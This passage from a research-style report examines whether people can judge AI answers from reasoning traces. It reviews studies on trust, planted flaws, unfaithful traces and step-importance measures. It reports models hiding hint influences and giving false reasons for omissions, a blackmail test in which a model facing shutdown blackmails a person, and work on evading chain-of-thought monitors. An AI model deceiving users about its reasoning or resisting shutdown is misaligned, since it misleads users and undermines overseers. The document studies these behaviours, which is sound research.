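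Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it is right on 950 of 1,000 questions and people accept answers at the same rates as in the experiment. With the full trace, they would reject about 238 right answers and accept 27 wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they would reject about 307 right answers and accept 23 wrong ones. They would therefore accept four fewer wrong answers but reject 69 more right ones. This could still be sensible in medicine, where accepting one wrong answer might do great harm, but probably not for homework.

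#### When people find a trace helpful

The experiment's best evidence for a persuasive effect comes from another question, which asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of post-hoc explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of full traces. The post-hoc explanations scored highest even though another model had written them without access to the trace.

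People accepted 87% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful. They judged the answer correctly 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Combined with the false-trust figures for the same judgements, these percentages imply the following acceptance rates.

| Participant's view of the full trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
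|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 53% | 22% |

Readers who found the trace helpful could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, while those who did not were much better at it. But participants were asked whether the trace was helpful after they had judged the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the AI was wrong. R1's traces may also have been more confused when its answers were wrong, and readers may have correctly taken the confusion as a warning. Either way, finding a trace helpful seems to be a poor reason to accept the answer.

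The summary of the integral problem shows how such a warning could disappear. The trace shows the integration by parts line by line and includes a doubt about using the symmetry rule, followed by a second derivation of the rule. The summary keeps the symmetry rule but replaces the integration with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". If the AI had made a mistake in those calculations, a reader of the summary could not have seen it.

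### Flaws that readers notice

Seeing an error in a displayed trace can help readers only if they recognize it as an error. The experiment with planted flaws mentioned earlier, which found that trust follows agreement, also measured how often people notice such errors. The researchers recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw a single example with a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the action was morally wrong. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the response from 1 to 7.

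The researchers first had a model write sound reasoning, which they checked by hand. They then planted one of three flaws in some of the examples:

- An omission removed a step that the verdict depended on, with small changes to the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly.
- A contradiction reversed a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- An invention added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

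Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the examples with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invention, but in only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the examples where the researchers had planted none. An omission is hard to notice because the text contains nothing false, so the reader has to work out what should be there. Some of the missing steps may also have seemed too obvious to state, so readers who filled them in without noticing were not necessarily careless.

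The AI models in the study had similar trouble. Given the same general question about errors, six models detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, telling a model which three kinds of flaw to look for raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with no increase in false alarms. More specific instructions might also help people, but the researchers did not test this. Omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning that the models wrote without planted errors, so people may most often encounter the flaw they are least likely to notice.

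#### Agreement and trust

The verdict strongly affected both error reports and trust. In the table, a "right" verdict matches the label in a published collection of moral judgements. The label reflects the majority view of the people who labelled the examples, and a participant could reasonably disagree with it.

| Reasoning | Errors reported, right verdict | Errors reported, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
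|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invention | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

On average, people trusted reasoning that contradicted itself but reached the right verdict (3.10) more than sound reasoning that reached the wrong one (1.97). Average agreement followed almost the same pattern. Because the researchers assigned examples at random, differences between participants alone cannot explain the difference between right and wrong verdicts. Flaws in the reasoning also affected trust, since a contradiction or an invention reduced it by about 1.4 points when the verdict was right.

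Readers reported 48% of omissions when the verdict was wrong and 31% when it was right, but with a wrong verdict they also reported more errors where there were none. Subtracting these false reports leaves 21 points for omissions with a wrong verdict and 27 with a right one. People who disagreed with the verdict were more suspicious of the reasoning but apparently no better at finding the missing step. Their suspicion may still have been reasonable, because an argument for a bad conclusion can depend on a poor moral premise, which none of the three categories covers.

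People who reported a planted flaw gave the response an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave an average of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning with no planted flaw. This suggests that people lower their trust when they notice an error, and that the main difficulty is noticing it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table because people chose whether to report an error, and someone who already distrusted the response may have looked harder for one.

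#### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. They added words such as "might" to some examples and "definitely" to others, while keeping the content and length nearly the same. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of examples with cautious wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. The effect of confident wording was statistically significant and was strongest for omissions. Ratings of agreement and trust barely changed.

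Confident wording therefore seems to make people less critical. The three percentages for wording average about 46%, but the detection rates for the three flaws average 58%, so the wording figures probably include the examples with no planted flaw. If so, part of the decrease may come from fewer false alarms, and confident wording may have harmed readers' ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning less than the percentages suggest.

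These examples were short explanations written by a model to instructions, and participants knew to look for errors. People reading several pages of a real trace for their own purposes would probably notice fewer contradictions. Most people also have opinions about moral verdicts before they read the reasoning, which is less true of answers to science problems. A reader with no idea what an integral should equal won't disagree with the answer, so disagreement can't prompt them to look more closely.

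### Why the results for full traces conflict

In all three experiments, people's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how well they judged it. Summaries increased trust in GPT-5 without improving scores, readers who found R1's traces helpful accepted nearly all of its wrong answers, and people trusted flawed moral reasoning when they agreed with its verdict. The results of the two experiments with summaries are also compatible. Fernandes and colleagues found no effect on scores, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment, correct judgements rose only from 53.8% to 56.2% with a summary, a difference that chance could easily explain.

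Their results conflict on the full trace. Showing it lowered scores on logic problems by 0.72 out of ten but raised correct judgements of science answers from 53.8% to 60.4%. The science result is statistically weak, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. If both results are real, the most likely explanation is that the two groups of participants differed in how well they did without the trace. People solving logic problems with only the AI's answer scored 6.18 when the AI scored 5, so they were already correcting some of its mistakes, and a long trace could interfere with that. On the science problems, people with only the answer did little better than guessing, so almost any relevant information could help.

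Palod and colleagues have some evidence on this point. Before each problem, they asked participants whether they could solve it. The table shows how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% |
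| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Among people who knew the answer, the results match those from the logic problems. The summary made almost no difference, and people shown the full trace made worse judgements. Among everyone else, people with a trace did better than people with only the answer. This difference would reconcile the two experiments, but each percentage comes from only part of an already small group. It is also unclear which category the people solving logic problems belong in. Many of them could probably solve a problem given enough time, which would put them in the middle category, where the trace appears to help.

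The tasks also differed. Participants judging a science answer only had to accept or reject it, and one clear contradiction in the trace could be enough to reject it. To score on a logic problem that the AI had got wrong, participants had to reject its answer and then find the right one among the remaining options. A trace could help them reject the wrong answer and still leave them unable to find the right one. Incentives differed too, since Palod and colleagues paid for correct judgements, whereas Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurately estimating one's own score.

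Finally, the traces came from different models, and only the logic experiment hid the answer behind a button. Fernandes and colleagues propose one follow-up using a trace and summary from the same model, and another independently varying how much reasoning people see and whether they must click for the answer. Either would be more informative if it reported results separately for right and wrong AI answers, because the existing scores cannot show whether the full trace made people trust the AI's mistakes or doubt its correct answers.

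## Measuring which steps change a model's answer

A displayed trace is most useful for judging an answer if it contains what led the model to that answer. Some researchers have tested whether traces leave out things that influenced the model. Others have measured how much each step in a trace changes the model's answer.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

To test whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer, researchers need to know at least one such influence, so they plant one themselves. In a hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the researchers check whether its trace mentions the hint.

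The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), its main result was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Young tried the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't hold for reasoning models in general, although even the best model left out about one hint in ten. The exact rates are uncertain because three automatic ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

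In a separate keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are much shorter than traces and leave most things out. Either way, users who see only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that a trace is unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. They argue that a few paragraphs cannot record everything that happened inside a large network, so a trace may be incomplete and still reflect part of what determined the answer. They ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed. They then replaced each failed trace with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and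 60% in one, so at least some of the failed traces had affected the answers.

The models also wrote many traces for the same question. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or formatting. This is a reasonable defence of using traces in research, but a weaker defence of showing them to users, who normally see only one.

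*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hint can influence a trace that never mentions it. In one experiment, the researchers took 40 questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer but didn't mention the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A reader may find no clearly wrong sentence in such a trace, because the bias lies partly in which facts the model brings up and which doubts it never raises.

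### Inserted reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the trace itself, whereas hint tests change the prompt. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence. An "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" version said, for instance, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

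| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Influence disclosed, extreme reason | Influence disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. The trace can therefore determine the answer, at least for lists with no single correct version. When asked why they had left the item out, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B, however, usually disclosed the plausible reason.

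The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. The paper says in one place that the researchers asked only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked after all 30,000 responses. If the rates count every response, R1 could have disclosed a plausible reason in at most 56.4% of them, because it listed the item in the rest. Its 35.3% disclosure rate would then be about 63% of the responses where the item was missing. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

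For a product, the result is mainly a reason to distrust explanations that a model writes afterwards. A user who could read the trace would have seen the inserted reason, but the model would usually have given a different one if asked to explain itself.

### When the task requires the trace

A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons and colleagues (2025), argues that traces are more informative when a task is too hard to do without them. ("Chain of thought" is another name for the trace.) Dhoot repeated this work on 11 models from six families. The models used simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate. For hints that required computation to get an answer, the rate was close to the baseline, presumably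 because the models could not do the computation without writing it down.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning instead of a story about the model's reasoning. However, METR was studying whether developers can monitor models. That may require only enough text to flag a problem, whereas a user checking a physics answer needs to find the particular step that went wrong.

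*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same difference inside Qwen3-4B, a small model. The researchers inserted flawed steps into the model's traces while it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful. In "hard" cases, defined as those in which the flawed steps affected the output, the model's internal representation of safety changed for many steps afterwards. In "easy" cases, the change was small and brief. Given that definition, some lasting internal change was to be expected in the hard cases.

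If Emmons and colleagues are right, users can rely more on the trace of a long calculation than on that of an easy question, but problems that are hard for the model are often hard for users too.

### Forcing an early answer

A trace that contains all the necessary work may also contain much that is unnecessary. To find out which steps matter, researchers can interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method and also tested adding mistakes to the trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) stopped a trace after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer, repeating this 100 times at each point.

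They then compared the answers before and after each sentence using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL(before ‖ after) = Σ p_before(x) × ln[p_before(x) / p_after(x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers x. The result is zero if the sentence leaves every answer as likely as before, and it grows the more the sentence changes the probabilities.

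When researchers forced a model to answer partway through its reasoning, calculations had the largest effects on its answer. That makes sense, because a model forced to answer before a calculation has to guess the result. But this method can miss the sentence that led the model to calculate. In one problem, a model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, the model started converting the number to decimal, which eventually gave 19. Forced answers showed no benefit from that sentence because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. When the researchers let the model continue normally, its chance of a correct answer rose sharply at that sentence.

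A sudden rise in the probability of the answer can also be misleading. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that models often reached the same answer when the trace was cut off just before such a jump. The jump therefore marked where the answer became settled, not necessarily the step that caused it.

### Deleting a step

Another approach is to remove one step and see whether the answer changes:

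necessity of step i = P(answer | whole trace) − P(answer | trace without step i)

Some studies count only whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), deleting a step changed o4-mini's answer in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks. The figure was 37% for a MiniMax model and 91% for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

A model that used its trace can still get a low figure. If a trace finds 13 by the Pythagorean theorem and then confirms it by another method, deleting either derivation leaves the other, so both seem unnecessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* acknowledges this problem and estimates that MiniMax's 37% would be consistent with about three separate derivations of each answer. The estimate is doubtful, because if each derivation were enough by itself, deleting one step should never change the answer.

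*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) therefore combines necessity with sufficiency, which is whether a step can support the answer when other parts of the trace cannot. By this combined score, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, had almost no effect on the answer. Steps with so little effect included some passages where models checked their own work.

Researchers can also keep deleting steps until only those needed for the same answer remain. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) calls these remaining steps a minimal core. The core usually contained the decisive equation, physical law or fact, while the deleted steps included checks, caveats and alternative derivations. A reader checking the answer may well need those deleted steps. In the triangle example, a second derivation of the third side could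 help a reader who doubts the first, even though it adds nothing once the model has 13.

### Resampling with and without a step

Deletion leaves the later text in place, even if the model would have written something else without the deleted step. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write everything after that point again. Bogdan and colleagues compared 100 continuations that began just before a sentence with 100 that began just after it:

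resampling importance of step i = KL(answers without step i ‖ answers with step i)

"Without step i" means only that the model was free to write something else at that point. It may write almost the same sentence again, in which case the comparison reveals little. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations whose next sentence had a clearly different meaning, as judged by another program:

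counterfactual importance of step i = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers with step i)

They tested a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, using ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations, almost the reverse of the result from forced answers. For example, once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the arithmetic usually follows, so most of the importance is assigned to the decision. The sample of 20 traces is small, and the researchers excluded problems that the model nearly always or almost never solved.

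The same method can show which earlier sentences lead to later ones. The researchers count how often a later sentence, or one with the same meaning, appears after step i, and subtract how often it appears after a different sentence. A positive difference means step i makes the later sentence more likely.

### Attention inside the model

When a model generates a token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much attention each sentence received from text at least four sentences later. They found that certain heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences. Plans, doubts and self-checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. Switching off receiver heads lowered accuracy more than switching off other heads at random. However, a sentence's position in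 the trace also affects how much attention it receives, and attention shows only where the model draws information from, not whether the answer would have changed without it.

A stronger test prevents the model from attending to one sentence and measures how its predictions for each later sentence change. In the base-16 problem, this showed a link between the sentence where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20 and a much later one where it explained why 20 was wrong. Such links could help someone follow a trace. However, models don't normally run with part of their text blocked, so some of the changes may come from the blocking itself.

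These measures agree only weakly with resampling. Receiver-head attention had an average correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later text, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For links between pairs of sentences, blocking and resampling correlated at 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. But using each measure to pick the five most important sentences would often produce different lists.

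### Advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a measure from reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward. Let s be the question plus the trace so far, and a the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a given answer when it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the step is in place. The advantage of the step is the difference:

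A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Researchers estimate both probabilities by resampling. If 26 of 50 continuations sampled from before a step reach the answer, and 47 of 50 sampled from after it do, the estimated advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

The table applies this to an invented trace for the triangle problem. The model ends with the correct answer, 30 cm. Before the first step, it has a 60% chance of reaching that answer.

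| Step | Chance of answering 30 after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The legs are 5 and 12. | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| 2. So the third side is 5 + 12 = 17. | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 |
| 3. Wait, it has to be shorter than the other two together. | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.20 = +0.55 |
| 4. Use Pythagoras: 25 + 144 = 169. | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.75 = +0.20 |
| 5. The root of 169 is 13. | 0.97 | 0.97 − 0.95 = +0.02 |
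| 6. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, so the perimeter is 30 cm. | 1.00 | 1.00 − 0.97 = +0.03 |

The advantages add up to 0.40, the final probability minus the starting one. The sum always equals this difference because the probability after one step is also the probability before the next.

Unlike KL divergence, advantage shows the direction of a change. If 34 is the only other answer the model gives, the KL divergence is 0.38 for the mistake in step 2 and 0.67 for the correction in step 3. Both numbers are positive, so they don't show which step helped. KL divergence also rises when probability moves from one wrong answer to another, while the advantage stays at zero.

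Whether a step's score is positive or negative depends on the chosen answer. Du and colleagues mostly use the answer the model gave, right or wrong. If the trace had ended in 34, the false claim in step 2 would have an advantage of +0.40, because it raised the chance of that answer from 40% to 80%. A step can therefore score high for helping to produce the answer even if the step is false.

#### Two similar sentences

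The 26 and 47 continuations above roughly match a real case. In a competition geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led it to find a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching that answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

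Du and colleagues say that the two sentences look equally important, but the second is more specific because it names a place to look. Naming a place doesn't guarantee finding an error, and a reader would have to know the geometry to see why point A mattered.

#### How often a single step matters

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction, as steps 2, 3 and 4 do in the table. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. These models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. They write hundreds of steps with it on, but still write out a solution with it off, usually in dozens of steps. With thinking mode off, 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential on one set of problems and 2.3% on another. With it on, the share was about 0.5%.

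The share is lower with thinking mode on partly because the traces are longer. Two steps make up two per cent of a 100-step solution but only half a per cent of a 400-step trace. Du and colleagues tested thinking mode only on the smallest model and left out traces longer than 600 steps, so the rate in the far larger models behind current products is unknown.

Consequential steps were less common on easy problems, partly because the model was already likely to reach its answer. With thinking mode on, 61% of the smallest model's responses had a more than 50% chance of ending in the correct answer at every step, compared with 24% with it off. The starting probability comes from continuations in which the model writes a full solution, so a high value means that the model reliably solves the problem by writing. It might still fail if it had to answer at once, so Du and colleagues go too far in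 concluding that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

In hint tests, advantage can also show whether the steps in a trace affected the answer. Du and colleagues asked the smallest model, with thinking mode on, to judge 100 anecdotes about personal conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. That fell to 15% when the prompt said that an expert considered the writer blameless. In most responses with the hint, then, no single step made much difference, even if it mentioned the expert. A trace can therefore acknowledge a hint and still consist mostly of text that did not help settle the answer.

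### Precision and cost

Fifty continuations per step give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 50% both before and after a step, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 10 points. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two such estimates can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 continuations per step.

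They get around this by combining neighbouring steps. If the probability stays level for 25 steps, jumps, and then stays level for another 25, there are 1,250 continuations on each side of the jump. A statistical procedure finds where the jumps most likely are, and the researchers keep those that are probably larger than 0.1 and belong to exactly one step. When they split their data in half, 97% to 99% of the steps selected from one half also passed in the other, against 10% to 36% for a simple step-by-step comparison.

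Strict selection makes the selected steps more reliable but leaves others out. The procedure detected 17,310 changes in probability and kept 7,563. It also handles gradual changes poorly. In simulated traces where the probability rose steadily over five steps, it attributed the whole rise to a single step 81% of the time. The 2% figure therefore reflects sharp jumps, and the share of steps with some effect on the answer could be much higher.

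For a trace of 300 steps, 50 continuations per step come to 300 × 50 = 15,000 continuations. If each step is about 30 tokens long, the trace has 9,000 tokens, and a continuation averages about half that, or 4,500 tokens. The total is then 15,000 × 4,500 = 67.5 million tokens, which is 7,500 times the length of the original trace. With 392 continuations per step, it would be about 59,000 times the length. Forcing an early answer takes far less computation because each attempt needs only a few tokens, and deleting a step can take as little as one new answer per step. These differences matter for any product that would use such scores in a display, since the 67.5 million tokens cover only one trace for one question.

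### Why the measures disagree

Most of o4-mini's steps appear necessary when measured by deletion, while about 2% of a small Qwen model's steps appear consequential when measured by advantage. The models and problems were different, but the two measures would probably give different results even on the same trace.

Step 5 of the invented trace, "The root of 169 is 13", illustrates one reason. Finding the perimeter requires the third side, which this step gives, yet the step's advantage is only 0.02. Suppose that 39 of every 40 continuations give the root as 13, and that 97% of these reach the answer 30, compared with 17% of the others. The chance of reaching 30 is then (39/40 × 0.97) + (1/40 × 0.17) = 0.95 before the step and 0.97 after it. The advantage is small because the model would almost always write the step anyway. If every continuation included it, the advantage would be zero.

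Comparing the step only with different ones gives 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Du and colleagues prove that this "leave-one-out" advantage equals the ordinary advantage divided by the chance that the model writes something else:

A_LOO(s, a) = A(s, a) / [1 − P(a | s)]

Here the leave-one-out advantage is 0.02 / (1/40) = 0.80. The ordinary advantage measures how much the step changed the model's prospects, while the leave-one-out advantage measures how much worse they would have been with some other step. The leave-one-out advantage is hard to estimate because 100 continuations would include only two or three without the step. Researchers also have to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same one, which is why Du and colleagues did not measure this advantage.

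A second reason is that a deleted idea can return. A model that doesn't plan to use Pythagoras in step 4 may do so in step 7, and the original sentence then appears to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept intervening whenever an idea came back, and counted how many times they had to do so before it stayed away. They call this count the idea's resilience. They then calculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned:

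importance++ of step i = KL(answers when no later step repeats the idea ‖ answers with step i)

They applied this to a test in which an AI model can blackmail a person who is about to shut it down. The traces sometimes contain statements that the model's survival comes first. These statements had almost no effect on the decision, although they would seem to explain the blackmail, and they disappeared after one to four interventions. Plans to use the person's secret had more effect. The ordinary counterfactual measure had shown little difference between types of sentence.

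The new measure also has a weakness, because it selects continuations by what happens later. A trace that never again mentions a blackmail plan may have turned harmless for some other reason, and the measure would then wrongly attribute the change to the missing sentence. This could inflate the importance of plans. It matters less for the statements about survival, which scored close to zero despite it.

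The third reason is that edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. In the same blackmail test and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Some were handwritten or came from other traces, and these had little effect on the final decision. Others were sentences the model itself had produced when the researchers resampled it at that point, and these sometimes prevented blackmail altogether. In the blackmail test, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled sentences. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that doubts in a trace don't matter.

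Artificial text can be effective, as the experiment with Einstein shows. But those insertions directly instructed the model to leave a name out, whereas a doubt doesn't specify what the model should do. The effect of an edit may therefore depend on what the model is told to do as well as on how natural the text is.

Every measure that scores one step at a time has difficulty detecting influences that build up slowly. When Du and colleagues' smallest model reached a wrong answer with thinking mode on, the probability of that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and jumped in 24%. The traces shaped by an unmentioned hint showed a similar gradual pattern. Every step in such a trace may fall below the threshold for importance, even though the steps together determine the answer.

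## Whether readers can pick out the steps that matter

Measuring which steps changed a model's answer can take thousands of extra continuations. Users see only the text, so unless a product marks the important steps, they have to recognise them by reading. The available tests each cover part of this skill. In one, people had to say which earlier sentence a later one depended on. In another, language models had to predict which steps changed the answer. In a third, students looked for planted errors in short explanations.

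### Which earlier sentence a later one depended on

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 graduates whose first language was English. Each answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions in about an hour, with bonuses for high scores. The questions were based on traces that R1 and Qwen3-32B generated for 15 school mathematics problems.

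Each question showed a problem and part of a trace, ending with a target sentence. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would make the model write a different sentence in place of the target. As a hint, they saw how that different sentence would begin.

To set the correct answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose the most probable next token, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 meant the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant it had not. The researchers discarded anything in between. They checked 200 ratings by hand and agreed with all of them. Each question then combined one sentence that had an influence with three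 that had none.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. Scientific or technical education, experience with AI, and time spent on a question made no clear difference.

Participants were not choosing at random, since at least half of them picked the same option on 25 of the 50 questions. That option was correct on only 40% of those 25 questions according to the main text, or 42% according to the abstract. People evidently shared an idea of how the sentences were connected, but it was usually wrong by the researchers' measure.

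The average also combines very different scores for R1 and Qwen. Participants scored 37.8% on R1's traces, well above chance, but 20.9% on Qwen's, worse than guessing. Something in the Qwen questions must have drawn people towards wrong options. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could explain much of the difference.

#### The sprint example

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres that makes. The target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

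| Option | Earlier sentence | Does deleting it change the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints | No |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | No |

When the researchers deleted option C, the model's next sentence changed and began "So first, maybe I should find". Option B looks like the natural choice because it contains the 60 metres, but deleting it left the next sentence unchanged because the model could still read that number in the problem itself.

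The deletion changed the model's next sentence, which is all the test measures. The researchers stopped the model there, so they did not find out whether it would still have reached 540 metres. It probably would have, since both models solved all 15 problems.

Another question shows even more clearly that a sentence can change without changing the result. A model had to find 25% of 16 and divided 16 by 4. Without the sentence "Let me calculate 25% of 16", it started from 0.25 instead, which also gives 4. Most participants answered this question correctly, but they had not identified a step that affected the model's answer.

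No reader could be expected to spot some of the influences. In a problem about buying 16 glasses, R1 worked out the correct total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that influenced this check was the first in the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to its conclusion. Participants most often chose the calculation of the discounted price, which is a reasonable thing to check. This example supports Levy and colleagues' view that models use language differently from people. On a harder problem, skipping a check like this might also lead the model to a wrong answer.

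#### What the low score shows

Turning off randomness makes the test repeatable, but it also hides the size of an effect. If the model has a 51% chance of starting its next sentence with "Each" and a 49% chance of starting with "So", a deletion that moves two percentage points from "Each" to "So" changes the output, and the deleted sentence counts as influential. Another deletion might lower the chance of "Each" from 95% to 55%. The model would still start with "Each", so the test would show no effect even though the change in probability was much larger. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by resampling.

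Levy and colleagues argue that people cannot understand a model's process from its text unless they can recognise these links. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to know why the model wrote a particular sentence, but someone who only wants to check the answer can multiply 3 × 3 × 60 without knowing why the model mentioned the length of a sprint.

The test therefore does not show that readers miss the steps that change an answer. The researchers chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences. But when a model always solves a problem, few of its sentences are likely to change the answer. The low score is better evidence against reading a trace as a story in which each sentence follows from the ones that seem to lead to it.

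### Language models as readers

Du and colleagues did use each step's measured effect on the answer, but their readers were language models. The readers had to find consequential steps, defined as those that change the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each step, they saw the problem, its reference answer, the full solution and the step itself.

Four Qwen models, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, acted as untrained judges, estimating how much each step had changed that chance. The researchers told them in the instructions that most steps make little difference. They also trained the same four models on solutions with known measurements and called the trained versions critics. Both judges and critics then rated solutions that the critics had not seen in training.

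#### How the scoring works

Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a reader who called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. To avoid rewarding that strategy, Du and colleagues ranked the steps by predicted importance and checked how high the consequential ones ranked.

Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential. Recall is the share of all consequential steps that are selected. Selecting more steps from the ranking raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve combines the two into a single score, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

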